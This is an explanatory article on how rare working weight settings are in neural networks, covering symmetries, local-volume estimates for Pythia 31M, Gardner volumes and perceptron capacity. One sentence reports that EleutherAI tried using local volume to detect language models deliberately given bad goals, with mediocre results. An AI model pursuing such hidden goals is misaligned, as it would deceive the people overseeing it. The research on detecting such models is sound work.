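# How many settings of a neural network's weights work?

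## What does it mean for a setting of the weights to work?

An artificial neural network, such as a chatbot or an image classifier, is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers. What it computes is determined by a list of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the fixed pattern of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps applied to an input. The weights start at random values, and a training procedure adjusts them until the network does its job. Almost all random values give a useless network. Researchers in machine learning and statistical physics have tried to work out how rare the useful ones are, and their answers range from one in two to one in a number with hundreds of millions of digits. Much of that spread arises because they counted different things.

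### A network with six weights

Suppose a network must report the distance between two numbers, $|x_1 - x_2|$. It has two hidden units, so called because they sit between input and output, and six weights:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, w_1x_1 + w_2x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, w_3x_1 + w_4x_2), \qquad y = w_5h_1 + w_6h_2.$$

The function $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, is called ReLU. The setting $(1, -1, -1, 1, 1, 1)$ works perfectly. With these weights, $h_1$ equals $x_1 - x_2$ when that is positive, $h_2$ equals $x_2 - x_1$ when that is positive, and $y$ is their sum.

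Let $N$ be the number of weights. Each complete setting is then a point in an $N$-dimensional space, called the weight space. Here $N$ is six. Kimi K3, a large language model, has 2.8 trillion weights (Kimi, 2026), so its weight space has 2.8 trillion dimensions.

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network does on given data. For the distance task, it could be the average of $(y - |x_1 - x_2|)^2$. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the perfect setting has a loss of 0 and the setting with all six weights at zero has a loss of 1/6. The loss landscape is the surface whose height above each point of weight space is the loss at that point.

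Training lowers the loss on a set of examples called the training data. Engineers then check the network on the test data, which are examples it was not trained on, and its performance there is called its generalisation. The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It takes a small batch of training examples, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss on that batch, changes all the weights slightly in the directions that lower the loss, and repeats with another batch. For example, suppose $w_5$ is 0.5 when it should be 1. On the inputs 0.9 and 0.1, the network outputs 0.4 instead of 0.8, so a step of SGD slightly raises $w_5$, along with $w_1$ and $w_2$, which feed the same unit.

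### Many settings, one function

Other settings compute exactly the same function as the perfect setting above. Swapping the two hidden units gives $(-1, 1, 1, -1, 1, 1)$. Doubling the weights into the first unit and halving the weight out of it gives $(2, -2, -1, 1, \tfrac12, 1)$, which leaves the output unchanged because $\max(0, 2z) = 2\max(0, z)$. Any positive factor works in place of 2, and each unit can have its own, so the perfect settings form continuous surfaces that extend to infinity.

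These exchanges are called weight symmetries. A hidden layer of $d$ units has $d!$ equivalent orderings and, with ReLU, $d$ free scaling factors (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), lists sign flips for networks that use tanh instead of ReLU, and a much larger family of symmetries for attention, the central component of language models. Two of the weight matrices in attention affect the output only through their product, so multiplying any invertible matrix into the first and its inverse into the second leaves the output unchanged.

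Some settings can be changed in ways beyond swapping and rescaling without affecting the output. If both weights into a hidden unit of the distance network are negative, the unit never switches on for inputs between 0 and 1, so the weight out of it can take any value. Researchers only partly know how often such settings occur. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that, in networks whose layers are wide enough, a region of settings with nonzero volume has no symmetries beyond swapping and rescaling.

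So counting settings is different from counting functions, and the difference can be large. Suppose each weight is as likely to be negative as positive. Then in one setting out of sixteen, all four input weights are negative, both hidden units stay off, and the network outputs zero for every pair of inputs between 0 and 1. These settings make up a sixteenth of weight space and all compute the same function, while the settings that compute the distance function exactly have zero volume, and only approximations to it have any volume. Studies of the working fraction count settings because random guessing and SGD both pick a point in weight space, so they are more likely to find a function that many points compute.

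Symmetry gives each working setting many copies, but too few to show that working settings are common. Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, revisit a 1988 argument by John Denker and Ben Wittner that if one working setting exists, all its reorderings work too, so the working fraction is at least the number of orderings divided by the number of settings. Take a square block of weights between two layers of 1,000 units, with 16 bits per weight. The units of one layer have about $10^{2568}$ orderings, and the block has about $10^{4.8\text{ million}}$ settings. The number of settings grows much faster with width than the number of orderings, so the bound is useless for wide networks.

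### Three choices behind any fraction

Infinitely many settings work and infinitely many fail, so instead of counting them, researchers ask how likely a randomly picked setting is to work. To define this probability, they must specify the task, how the setting is picked, and how well the network must perform to count as working.

The reference distribution is the rule for picking a setting of the weights. It can't give every point in weight space the same probability density, because weight space has infinite volume. Any positive density would add up to an infinite total, and a density of zero would add up to zero, but a probability distribution has to add up to one.

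Comparing plain volumes does not work either, because they can be infinite. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the region of nearly constant loss around any minimum has infinite volume, so long as neither layer's weights are all zero. Their proof uses the rescaling trick. They start with a box around the minimum, small enough that the loss hardly changes inside it. Multiplying the first layer by some factor and dividing the second by the same factor moves the box elsewhere without changing its losses. If the layers have different numbers of weights, a suitable factor makes the moved box arbitrarily large. If they have equal numbers, the box keeps its volume, but different factors can produce infinitely many copies that do not overlap. Volumes can also be infinite because some weights have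 no effect. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, worked with a set of small images of digits in which several pixels are never used. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the network's behaviour on those images.

It is legitimate to use a uniform distribution over a finite box, but the fraction of settings that work may depend on the box. If all six weights of the distance network must lie between −0.2 and 0.2, its output never exceeds 0.16 for inputs between 0 and 1, and no setting in the box comes close to working. For some tasks, the size of the box doesn't matter. Peleg and Hein (2024) point out in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that a ReLU classifier without added constants picks the class with the largest output, and multiplying all the weights in a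 layer by the same positive number multiplies every output by that number, which doesn't change which output is largest.

The usual choice is the initialisation distribution, from which engineers draw the starting weights. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) derived a standard recipe for ReLU networks, in which each weight is drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on zero with standard deviation $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of connections into the unit. The aim is to stop signals from growing or fading exponentially as they pass through the layers. If the standard deviation were 10% too large, a signal would grow about 117-fold over fifty layers. Large language models start in much the same way. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights whose starting values were drawn from a bell curve with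 its tails cut off.

This distribution adds up to one, and training starts from it, so the working fraction under it indicates how much is left for training to do. Choosing it is still a convention. *Neural Thickets* (2026) instead draws settings from near a model that has already been through general training, and measures what share of them do better on a particular task. The share is negligible in small models but substantial in large, well-trained ones.

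Whether a setting works depends on the threshold. If a loss below 0.2 counts as working, the distance network works with every weight at zero. In a large network, a small change to the threshold has an enormous effect on how many settings work. Scherlis and Belrose measure local volume, which is the probability, under the reference distribution, of the region around one trained network in which behaviour stays nearly the same. Near the trained network, the difference in behaviour grows roughly as the square of the distance. The radius of the region therefore grows as the square root of the permitted difference, and in a network with $N$ weights its volume grows as the permitted difference to the power $N/2$. Scherlis and Belrose found about that exponent in Pythia 31M, a language model with some 31 million weights, whose local volume they estimated at one in $10^{360\text{ million}}$. With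 that exponent, making the threshold ten times stricter divides the probability by roughly another $10^{15\text{ million}}$.

We can avoid picking a threshold by counting the settings at each value of the loss. Physicists call these counts a density of states. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) estimates it for small networks with $N$ weights, each either +1 or −1, so there are exactly $2^N$ settings in total.

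The definition of the task has to include the data, because fitting thirty images is easier than fitting thirty thousand. A setting that fits every training image, known as an interpolating network, may still do badly on new ones. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) sort settings by both training and test accuracy. They stress that whether a setting generalises well depends on which new data one chooses for the test, not just on the training set.

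### A case with an exact answer

Suppose a single unit has $N$ weights and outputs only the sign of $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_Nx_N$. It receives $P$ inputs, each with a required output sign, and the inputs are mutually orthogonal (at right angles to one another). An $N$-dimensional space has room for only $N$ such directions, so $P$ is at most $N$. We draw the weights independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero.

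For a single input the chance of the right sign is one half, because reversing every weight reverses the answer and the bell curve gives both versions the same probability. For two inputs $a$ and $b$, the sums $w \cdot a$ and $w \cdot b$ follow a joint Gaussian distribution whose covariance is proportional to $a \cdot b$, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent. The same holds for all $P$ inputs, so the chances multiply:

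$$\text{working fraction} = \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \dots \times \tfrac12 = 2^{-P}.$$

In three dimensions, for example, three perpendicular planes cut space into eight equal corners, and all three signs are right in exactly one of them.

For $P = 100$ the fraction is about $10^{-30}$. It does not depend on $N$, so a random setting is as likely to work for a unit with a hundred weights as for one with a billion. Working settings are rare because of the number of independent conditions the weights must meet.

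If every weight is +1 or −1, we can check the figure by counting. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each zero except in one place, and that place is different for each input. Each required sign then determines one weight, so exactly one of the $2^{100}$ (about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$) settings works. Mele and colleagues note that a computer checking one setting every nanosecond would need more than $10^{13}$ years to check them all.

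Real inputs are rarely orthogonal, and the angle between them affects how often random weights work. If two inputs lie 10 degrees apart and need the same sign, the unit gets both right with probability 170/360, or 47%, compared with 25% for orthogonal inputs. If they need opposite signs, the probability is 10/360, under 3%. Bernstein and Yue work out the extremes for infinitely wide networks with random weights and $n$ training examples in two classes. When the outputs on different examples are uncorrelated, the fraction of settings that work is $2^{-n}$. When outputs always agree within a class and always disagree across classes, the fraction is one half, regardless of $n$. Peleg and Hein use $2^{-n}$ as the baseline for their experiments, and warn that a random network can do worse than this on a few examples if it tends to give every input the same answer.

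### Why the fractions are so small

Tiny fractions are common in high dimensions, so a tiny fraction of working settings need not mean that each weight has to be set precisely. The volume of a ball in $N$ dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power $N$, so shrinking the radius by 1% leaves $0.99^N$ of the volume. This is 98% for a flat disc, 37% in 100 dimensions, and about one part in 23,000 in 1,000 dimensions. In a billion dimensions it is about one part in $10^{4.4\text{ million}}$, though the smaller ball is still 99% as wide as the larger one in every direction. Similarly, if a task required only that each of a billion weights have the right sign, one setting in $10^{301\text{ million}}$ would work.

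Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent such numbers, so researchers report their logarithms. Bernstein and Yue define the information content of the settings that fit the data as $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is their probability under the reference distribution. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and the orthogonal example with $P = 100$ has exactly 100 bits. Guess and check, which draws settings at random until one fits, takes $1/p$ draws on average. Estimates of $10^{-360\text{ million}}$ and $10^{-356\text{ million}}$ differ by a factor of $10^{4\text{ million}}$, but their logarithms differ by only about 1%, which counts as agreement in this subject.

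### Two meanings of "sparse"

People call working settings sparse when they mean that such settings are rare in weight space. They also call a single network sparse when many of its weights are zero, usually because someone has removed the ones it could do without. These two meanings have little to do with each other. A network whose weights are all zero is as sparse as possible but useless for nearly everything, and one of the rare settings that work may have no zeros at all. Language-model developers use the word in a third way. Sirovatka and colleagues call their 400-billion-weight model sparse because it uses only 13 billion of its weights for any one piece of text, even though none of its weights has to be zero.

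## What is the chance of guessing a working language model?

Scherlis and Belrose give the closest thing to an answer. They estimate that random weights have about one chance in $10^{360\text{ million}}$ of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model. They compare this to correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. EleutherAI, the research group where both of them worked, trained the model to help researchers study how language models work inside.

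### What counts as the same model

A language model reads some text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose that at some point in a text the trained model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, and another network gives it $q_i$. Scherlis and Belrose measure the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

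The KL divergence between two networks' predictions is zero if they give the same probabilities for every token and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Scherlis and Belrose averaged it over 20 passages of text totaling 10,926 tokens, and counted a network as equivalent to Pythia 31M if the average was below 0.01 nats.

The test is strict. If the trained model gives two tokens equal probability, a network that gives them 57% and 43% already differs from it by the full amount allowed at that point in the text. The test also doesn't depend on which token actually came next, so a network that predicted text much better than Pythia 31M would fail it.

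### Measuring a region along random lines

The settings that pass could form a very complicated shape. Scherlis and Belrose measure only part of it. They start from the trained network, which they call the anchor, and include a setting only if every point on the straight line from the anchor to it also passes. Mathematicians call such a region a star domain. For example, the lit part of the floor in an L-shaped room with one lamp is a star domain, since light reaches every spot with a clear line to the lamp but misses the area around the corner.

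To measure a star domain, it is enough to know how far it extends in each direction. Scherlis and Belrose pick a random direction $u$, move all the weights some distance along it, and run the network on the test passages. If the network still passes, they try a greater distance, and if it fails, a smaller one. By repeatedly halving the interval in which the edge must lie (a binary search), they soon find the distance $r(u)$ at which the network stops passing. The volume of the region is then

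$$V = \omega_N \times \text{average of } r(u)^N,$$

where $\omega_N$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $N$ dimensions. In two dimensions this is $\pi$ times the average of $r^2$, which for a circle is the usual formula for its area.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, had used this estimator on small classifiers. They measured 3,000 random directions around each trained network and put the edge where the loss on the training data reached 0.1. Scherlis and Belrose replaced the loss with the KL divergence. They also replaced plain volume, which can be infinite, with probability under the initialisation distribution. If $\theta$ is the anchor and $\rho$ the probability density of the starting weights, the local volume is

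$$p = S_N \times \text{average of } \int_0^{r(u)} \rho(\theta + t u)\, t^{N-1}\, dt,$$

where $S_N$ is the surface area of the ball of radius 1. Setting $\rho$ to 1 everywhere gives back the formula for plain volume.

### Why random lines miss most of the volume

Both formulas are exact if one averages over all directions, but averaging over a few thousand random directions gives an answer that is far too small. Scherlis and Belrose found that for real networks it is too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

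The reason is easiest to see when the region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, whose half-lengths along its $N$ axes are $R_1, \dots, R_N$. Its volume is proportional to the product of all the half-lengths, so a ball of the same volume has a radius equal to their geometric mean. But a random direction in a space with many dimensions points a little along every axis at once, and the distance to the edge is given by

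$$\frac{1}{r(u)^2} = \sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{R_i^2} \approx \text{average of } \frac{1}{R_i^2}.$$

So $r^2$ is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-lengths, which depends mostly on the short axes. Suppose the half-length is 1 for half the axes and 10 for the rest. Nearly every random line then meets the edge at a distance of about 1.41, while the ball of equal volume has a radius of 3.16. The estimated radius is too small by a factor of 2.25, and the formula raises it to the power $N$, so for a network the size of Pythia 31M, the estimated volume would be too small by a factor of about $10^{10.7\text{ million}}$.

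The missing volume lies in directions that line up with the long axes, and these are so rare that a sample almost never includes one. Taking more samples hardly helps. The average depends almost entirely on the longest line in the sample. With 30 million weights, a line that is longer than another by one part in a million contributes more than $10^{13}$ times as much. Scherlis and Belrose saw this effect even in a network with 4,810 weights that classified images of digits.

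They address this with importance sampling. They draw a random direction and stretch it along the axes where they expect the region to be long, so that they sample those directions more often. They then divide each result by a factor that cancels the effect of the stretching. If the region were a perfect ellipsoid and they knew its axes, any one line would give the exact volume.

Scherlis and Belrose use a by-product of training to guess which axes are long. Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, called its second moment. The gradient is the slope of the loss, so a weight with a small second moment can usually change a lot before the loss does. On the digits network, using second moments worked about as well as calculating the curvature of the loss along each weight's axis. Using the full matrix of curvatures, which also covers combinations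 of weights, did much worse. Scherlis and Belrose found that surprising, and suggest that the directions that are flattest right next to the anchor may not be the ones in which the region extends furthest.

On Pythia 31M, the Adam method gave estimates several standard deviations above most of those from plain sampling. The higher estimates are almost certainly better. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive random quantity can greatly exceed its average, so the chance of overestimating the volume by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most one in $10^m$. There is no such limit on underestimates. In practice, the figure for Pythia 31M is therefore a lower bound on the local volume, and it is unknown how far below the true value it lies.

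### How the volume changes with training and with bad data

Scherlis and Belrose measured the local volume around copies of Pythia 31M that EleutherAI had saved throughout training. The volume dropped quickly at first, then declined smoothly and roughly exponentially. The more the network had learned, the less likely randomly chosen weights were to reproduce its behaviour.

They also compared two networks that did well on the same training data but differed on new data. Huang and colleagues had introduced a way to make such pairs, called poisoning, which trains a network to classify the training images correctly while getting a separate set of images wrong. On photographs of house numbers, their normal and poisoned networks were both perfect on the training set, but the normal one classified 97.1% of the test images correctly and the poisoned one 28.2%. They estimated that the basins around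 the good networks were at least $10^{10{,}000}$ times as large as those around the bad ones.

Scherlis and Belrose repeated this with a ConvNeXt, an image classifier, with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller volume, whether or not they used the Adam method. But its volume was larger for much of the training, and fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, around the time its performance on the two sets of held-out images diverged. Scherlis and Belrose think that poisoning at first only slowed the network's learning, and that the volume shrank once the network began to overfit, or fit its training data in ways that don't carry over to new data.

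This fits the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalise because the settings that generalise take up most of the volume. But a larger volume does not always mean a better network. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) applied the estimator of Huang and colleagues to several small tasks. They confirmed that poisoned networks have smaller basins, and found that adding as little as 3% of extra, wrongly labelled data shrinks the basin noticeably. They also compared networks trained on a small part of a dataset with networks trained on more of it, measuring the basins of both on the small part. On the image tasks, the networks trained on more data did far better on new images but had smaller basins. Fan and colleagues accept that the estimator's absolute values are unreliable, since they nearly always rise as one samples more directions. They argue that comparisons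 between networks of the same design still hold, because the differences are larger than the errors.

Local volume has been less useful for prediction. In a follow-up on small networks learning modular arithmetic, EleutherAI found that volume generally fell during training, but that networks with similar volumes could learn quite differently. The group also tried using volume to identify language models that had deliberately been given bad goals. The results were mediocre, and a version meant to flag unusual inputs did worse than chance. EleutherAI then said it had no plans to continue this line of research.

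### Probability as description length

Information theory offers another way to read these numbers, as the lengths of descriptions. Suppose two people use the same random number generator to produce the same endless list of random networks. One can send the other a network that behaves like Pythia 31M by sending the position of the first such network in the list. If a fraction $p$ of random networks qualify, that position will be around $1/p$, which takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to write down. The negative logarithm of the local volume is therefore the length of a description of the network's behaviour. By this measure, a network becomes more complex as it trains, and a poisoned network ends up more complex than a normal one. Statisticians have long argued that a model generalises better if it fits its data and has a short description, which is why Scherlis and Belrose expected the poisoned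 network to have the smaller volume.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) build a similar code, which gives a network a shorter description when more weight settings behave nearly the same way as it does. They also test a related quantity, the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of those settings shrinks as the cutoff for "nearly the same" tightens. Among Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, those with higher estimated coefficients tended to be harder to compress.

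For Pythia 31M, a chance of one in $10^{360\text{ million}}$ corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, or about 150 megabytes. An ordinary file of the model is smaller. *pythia-31m (fp32)*, which stores each weight as a 32-bit number, specifies every weight exactly in 122 megabytes. A good description of the network's approximate behaviour should be shorter than that, so the 360 million digits must include something besides the precision that the weights require.

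### Where the 360 million digits come from

Scherlis and Belrose do not break down their figure, and the arithmetic in this section is not theirs. EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M* lists the model's size as 30,494,720 weights. Dividing 360 million by that number gives 11.8 decimal digits per weight, as if each weight had to be right to about one part in a trillion.

A weight can use up digits in two ways. It may have to lie in a narrow range, and that range may be far from where the starting weights usually fall. If the starting weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that a random weight lands in a narrow range of width $\delta$ around the value $w$ is about $\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-w^2/2\sigma^2}$. The number of digits it costs is therefore

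$$\log_{10}\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}{\delta} \;+\; \frac{w^2}{2\sigma^2 \ln 10}.$$

The first term is the cost of tightness. It comes to 2.4 digits if the range is 1% of $\sigma$ and 6.4 digits if it is a millionth of $\sigma$. The second is the cost of distance, and it grows with the square of the distance:

| Distance of the weight from zero | Digits it costs |
|---|---|
| $1\sigma$ | 0.2 |
| $3\sigma$ | 2.0 |
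| $5\sigma$ | 5.4 |
| $7\sigma$ | 10.6 |

A weight that has moved out to $6.6\sigma$ and may vary by 1% of $\sigma$ would add about 11.9 digits to the odds against guessing it, most of them because the weight is so far out.

Scherlis and Belrose give no measurements that show how many of the digits come from tightness and how many from distance, but tightness is unlikely to account for all of them. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers differ by roughly one part in ten million, and changing a weight by much less than that has no effect once the computer rounds it. For a weight about as large as $\sigma$, tightness can therefore account for at most around 7 digits. The other 5 or so would have to come from distance, or from the estimate being too low. So the estimate doesn't mean that each weight must be correct to twelve digits for Pythia 31M to work.

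Some of the weights can't affect the result of this test. The model has a table with 256 weights for each of the 50,304 tokens in its vocabulary, and when it reads a token it looks up only that token's row. The test passages contain 10,926 tokens, many of them surely repeats, so at least 39,378 rows are never used. These rows hold 10.1 million weights, a third of the total, which could take any values without changing the network's output on those passages. An exact calculation would add no digits for them. At the average of 11.8 digits per weight, they would account for 119 million of the 360 million digits, but how much they actually contribute to the estimate is unknown.

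The way the estimate changes with the cutoff suggests that it counts weights with no effect as if they mattered. It grows roughly as the cutoff to the power $N/2$, but if a third of the weights have no effect, the exponent should be at most about $N/3$ for small cutoffs. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that $N/2$ is an artefact of their method, which hardly detects very flat directions unless the Adam correction finds them.

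If the exponent $N/2$ is correct, a looser cutoff makes little difference. Raising it from 0.01 nats to 1 nat multiplies the volume by $100^{N/2}$, or about $10^{30\text{ million}}$, which changes the estimate from one in $10^{360\text{ million}}$ to one in $10^{330\text{ million}}$. A network at the 1-nat cutoff already behaves quite differently from the trained model. On text produced by the trained model, it would typically give each token a little over a third of the probability that the trained model gives it.

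But the $N/2$ rule cannot hold at a cutoff as high as 11 nats. Untrained language models give roughly the same probability to every token, and one that did so exactly would be at most $\ln 50{,}304$, or 10.8 nats, away from Pythia 31M. Almost any random setting would therefore pass, yet the rule would still give a chance of one in $10^{314\text{ million}}$. Scherlis and Belrose report that their Adam method starts to fail at about 10 nats, so they would not have seen where the volume rises sharply.

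Counting reordered copies of the network barely changes the exponent. Each of the six layers of Pythia 31M has a block of 1,024 hidden units, which can be ordered in $1024! \approx 10^{2640}$ ways, giving about $10^{15{,}800}$ versions of the whole network. Reordering the eight attention heads in each layer adds about 28 digits to that number. Even if every copy has a separate region, counting them all only reduces the exponent from 360 million to 359.98 million.

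### From one network to all good ones

The estimate covers only the region around a single trained network, so it isn't the chance of guessing a working language model. Two models can predict text equally well overall while their predictions differ by much more than 0.01 nats, for example because one is better at recipes and the other at football scores. Each has its own region, and the fraction of settings that give a good language model is the total over all these regions.

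Nobody knows how many good models there are. Suppose a model of this size faced ten million independent choices about what to learn and could do equally well with either option in each. There would then be $2^{10\text{ million}}$ good models, or about $10^{3\text{ million}}$. If each had a region as large as that of Pythia 31M, the chance of hitting any of them would be one in $10^{357\text{ million}}$. Halving the exponent would take $10^{180\text{ million}}$ separate regions of that size. No one has ruled that out, and the exponent would also fall if the regions were larger than the estimate suggests.

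No comparable figure seems to exist for a larger language model. At the same 11.8 digits per weight, the chance for the largest Pythia model, with 11.8 billion weights, would be one in $10^{140\text{ billion}}$. But the rate may be different in larger models. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that as a language model's weights move in a random direction, its performance stays almost constant for some distance and then collapses, and that this distance is greater in larger models. If each weight can vary more in a larger model, it adds fewer digits to the total, but the total could still be higher because there are more weights.

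## How fast does the fraction shrink as there is more to learn?

In very small networks, researchers can count the working settings instead of extrapolating from the region around one trained network. The count depends heavily on the labels. With random labels, each new example rules out about half of the remaining settings at first and a larger share later, until none are left. If the labels follow a simple enough pattern, close to half of all settings can work no matter how many examples there are.

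### The average count

Most of the theory concerns the perceptron, the single unit with $N$ weights from the first section. Frank Rosenblatt proposed it in 1958 as a model of a neuron. Suppose a perceptron must learn $P$ examples whose inputs are random numbers and whose labels, +1 or −1, come from coin tosses. The labels follow no pattern, so the perceptron can only memorise them. Physicists call the ratio $P/N$ the load.

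Any setting of the weights gives one answer to each input, so it fits exactly one of the $2^P$ possible ways of labelling the inputs. The working fraction, averaged over all labellings, is therefore exactly $2^{-P}$. If each weight is +1 or −1, there are $2^N$ settings, and the average number of solutions is

$$2^N \times 2^{-P} = 2^{N-P}.$$

With 100 weights and 50 examples, this comes to $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) solutions among about $10^{30}$ settings. Someone guessing at random would need about $10^{15}$ tries to find one.

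This argument holds for any network that chooses between two answers, not just the perceptron. With ten possible answers, the average fraction is $10^{-P}$. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. If their labels were random, the average fraction of settings that fit them all would be one in $10^{60{,}000}$ for every architecture.

The formula also implies a limit on how much a perceptron with weights of ±1 can memorise. If there are more examples than weights, the average number of solutions is below one, so most data sets have none. With 20 more examples than weights, fewer than one data set in a million has a solution.

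### Why most data sets have fewer solutions than average

The average number of solutions doesn't describe a typical data set near the limit. With 1,000 weights and 900 examples, the average is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, solutions per data set, but almost every data set has none. The average is so high because a few data sets have enormous numbers of solutions.

Luck matters because the solutions resemble one another. Let $q$ be the overlap between two typical solutions, meaning the share of weights on which they agree minus the share on which they differ. When a new random example arrives, each solution's weighted sum (suitably scaled, and counted as positive if the answer is right) behaves like $\sqrt{q}\,z + \sqrt{1-q}\,u$. Here $z$ and $u$ are independent draws from a standard bell curve, $z$ is the same for all the solutions, and $u$ is different for each. The share of solutions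 that survive the new example is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\; z\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below $t$.

At a load of 0.5, $q$ is about 0.32. An example with $z = 1$ then leaves 75% of the solutions, and one with $z = -1$ leaves 25%. These shares average one half, but successive shares multiply, so one example of each kind leaves 19% of the solutions, whereas two exact halvings would leave 25%. The orthogonal inputs in the first section always gave exact halvings, so the fraction there was $2^{-P}$ for every labelling.

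Finding the typical number of solutions requires averaging its logarithm. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner worked out how to do this in the late 1980s. The Gardner volume $Z$ is the number of settings that fit all the examples or, if the weights are continuous, their volume. In a large perceptron, $(\log Z)/N$ is almost the same for every random data set, as *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) explains, so its average describes nearly all of them.

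Gardner used the replica method, which starts from the identity

$$\ln Z = \lim_{n \to 0} \frac{Z^n - 1}{n}.$$

For a whole number $n$, $Z^n$ counts the ways to pick $n$ settings that all work, and its average is much easier to calculate than the average of $\ln Z$. Physicists find a formula for the average of $Z^n$ when $n$ is a whole number, then let $n$ shrink to zero. This step has no general justification, so the results are predictions that mathematicians still have to prove.

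Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, derives the result for weights of ±1. The typical number of solutions is about $e^{Ns}$, where

$$s = -\frac{\hat q\,(1-q)}{2} + \mathbb{E}\ln\!\left(2\cosh\!\left(\sqrt{\hat q}\,z\right)\right) + \frac{P}{N}\;\mathbb{E}\ln\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\;z\right).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over $z$. The overlap $q$ and the auxiliary number $\hat q$ take the values at which small changes in either leave $s$ unchanged. The last term is the load times the average logarithm of the share of weight settings that still work after one more example.

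At a load of 0.5, solving these equations gives $s \approx 0.314$, while the average count corresponds to 0.347. For 100 weights and 50 examples, that is roughly $4.5 \times 10^{13}$ solutions, about a twenty-fifth of the average, though the formula is exact only for very large $N$. The next example would typically leave 43% of these solutions. The overlap $q$ grows with the load, and when the solutions are about to run out, each new example leaves only about a third of those remaining. With far more weights than examples, $q$ is close to zero and the typical count is close to the average. *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem* (Huang, Wong and Kabashima, 2013) confirmed the calculated counts with simulations on individual data sets.

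### Where the solutions run out

The load at which solutions disappear is called the capacity. For continuous weights it is 2, and Thomas Cover proved this in 1965 by counting regions. Each example cuts the weight space in two with a flat surface through the origin, and the settings on one side of the cut get that example right. Together, $P$ cuts divide the space into regions, one for each labelling that the perceptron can produce. Call their number $C(P, N)$. A new cut is itself a space of $N-1$ dimensions, which the earlier cuts divide into $C(P, N-1)$ pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. So

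$$C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N-1), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad C(P, N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

This holds as long as the inputs are not specially aligned, and random inputs almost never are. With two weights, for example, four inputs correspond to four lines through the centre of a plane. These lines cut the plane into eight sectors, so the perceptron can produce 8 of the 16 possible labellings.

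Dividing $C(P,N)$ by $2^P$ gives the chance that a random labelling has a solution. It equals the chance of getting fewer than $N$ heads in $P-1$ coin tosses. This chance is 1 if $P$ is at most $N$, and one half if $P = 2N$. With 100 weights, a perceptron can almost always fit 150 random examples, but fits 250 less than once in a thousand tries. The drop becomes sharper as $N$ grows. Gardner's method also gives a capacity of two examples per weight, and shows that the region of solutions shrinks towards a single direction as $P/N$ approaches 2.

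Weights of ±1 run out of solutions much sooner. The allowed settings are the corners of a cube, and the region that fits the data can have volume without containing any corner. Gardner and Bernard Derrida first applied the replica method to this case, but their answer exceeded the limit set by the average count, according to *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019). In 1989, Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard found the mistake. The formula for $s$ eventually goes negative, which would mean a typical data set had between zero and one solutions. They concluded that solutions disappear when $s$ reaches zero, at a load of about 0.833. According to Malatesta, two typical solutions still differ in about 22% of their weights at that point.

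A weight of ±1 holds one bit, and so does a random label, so no storage method can fit more than one label per weight. The perceptron reaches 83% of that limit.

Proving the figure of 0.833 took 37 years. In the late 1990s, mathematicians could show only that the capacity was below 0.9963. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) lowered that upper bound to 0.847. *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (Jian Ding and Nike Sun, 2018) proved that the capacity is at least the predicted value, and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) proved that it is at most that value. Both proofs assumed that an explicit function never rises above zero. Plots and ordinary computer calculations suggested this was true, but they couldn't prove it because of rounding errors.

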